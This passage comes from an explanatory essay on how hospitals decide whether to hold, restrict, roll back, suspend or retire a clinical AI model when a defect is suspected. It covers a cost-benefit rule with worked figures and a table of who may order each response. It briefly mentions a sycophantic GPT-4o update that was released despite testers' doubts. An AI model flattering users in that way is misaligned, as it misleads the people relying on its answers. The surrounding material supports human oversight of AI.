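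P × H > C

Holding the model during an investigation is worthwhile if the probability of a serious defect, multiplied by the harm the defect would cause in that time, is greater than the loss from doing without the model. At a probability of 20%, the harm would have to be more than five times the loss.

| Evidence, using the earlier illustrative figures | Probability of corruption | Holding pays if the harm exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
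|---|---|---|
| No review yet | 2% | 50 |
| One alarm | 20% | 5 |
| Two independent alarms | 75% | 1.3 |

These are probabilities of any corruption, much of which may be harmless. If only half of corrupted models had a serious defect, the probability of a serious defect after one alarm would be 10%, and the harm would have to exceed ten times the cost to justify acting.

H should include only harm that the hold would prevent. Suppose a defect affects 0.5% of the 10,000 daily cases and the investigation takes five days. The model would make 250 wrong outputs, and if clinicians caught 44% of them, 140 would get through. Suppose also that clinicians need an extra minute per case without the model. At $200 an hour, that costs about $167,000 over the five days. If the probability that the defect is real is 20%, holding the model is worthwhile when the harm would exceed about $833,000, or roughly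 $6,000 for each error that gets through. A missed pneumonia could easily do more harm than that, but a clumsy phrase in a report would not.

Delay can harm patients as well as cost money. If there are too few staff to take on the extra work, a hold will make some patients wait longer for a diagnosis. The estimates of P and H will be rough, so the decision-makers should check whether a reasonable change in either would reverse the decision. If it would, a second audit sample may be worth the 50 hours it takes, perhaps with the model's use restricted in the meantime.

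Delaying a model's release is usually less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because users still have the old version, so a weaker warning is enough to justify a delay. OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts looks poor by this standard, since it could have kept the existing model for a few more days or weeks.

### Responses short of withdrawal

A narrower response can prevent most of the harm at a fraction of the cost of a full hold. If the errors affect only children, and children make up 5% of cases, a hospital can stop using the model for children and keep it for adults. If the cost falls in proportion, this restriction costs 5% as much as a full hold, so at a 20% probability of a defect it is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds a quarter of the cost of a full hold. The defect may also affect adults in ways nobody has noticed, so auditors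 should sample adult cases before relying on the restriction.

*A prebill control plane for record integrity* proposes setting such responses in advance for AI that helps write hospital records. Experts would check statements from a sample of records and calculate the share that the evidence doesn't support. If this share passed a preset limit or kept rising, the hospital would escalate the problem, review the system's configuration, narrow its use or pause it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that reviews of the field often call for explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model, but it presents these as suggestions rather than a validated checklist.

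Someone also needs the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who redesign or retrain the system, and people who enforce the rules. The table applies this distinction to a hospital, and its assignments are untested suggestions.

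| Response | Main cost or limit | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A few minutes, and the defect remains | The clinician handling the case |
| Review a second sample | About 50 expert hours, while the model stays in use | The head of the audit |
| Require a second expert's approval for affected cases | Extra expert time, and experts may miss errors | The head of the department |
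| Stop using the model for one group | Staff take back that group's cases | The head of the department |
| Return to an earlier version | Users lose later improvements, and the old version may share the defect | The hospital's safety officer, with the vendor's help |
| Suspend the model | Staff take back all its cases | The safety officer, without waiting for a committee |
| Retrain the model | Time and money, with no guarantee of removing the defect | The developer, at the hospital's request |
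| Retire the model | The hospital needs a replacement or more staff | The hospital's AI committee |

A hospital can stop using a model it bought, but it usually can't retrain the model and may need the vendor to restore an old version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals keep control of versions and be able to suspend an update or return to the previous version. Hospitals should settle this in the contract, before an alarm occurs.

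It is often unclear who has the authority to suspend a model. One UK radiologist told Chow and colleagues that many hospital trusts had no AI committee, and a US radiologist said the field first needed to define an "AI adverse event" before anyone could report one properly. A hospital can start by naming one person who may suspend a model without anyone else's approval, and a deputy for when that person is away.

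Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it. A restart could require approval from both the safety officer and the head of the department, after experts have judged the repaired version on the disputed cases and on a new random sample. Neither approver's pay or reputation should depend on having the model back in use.
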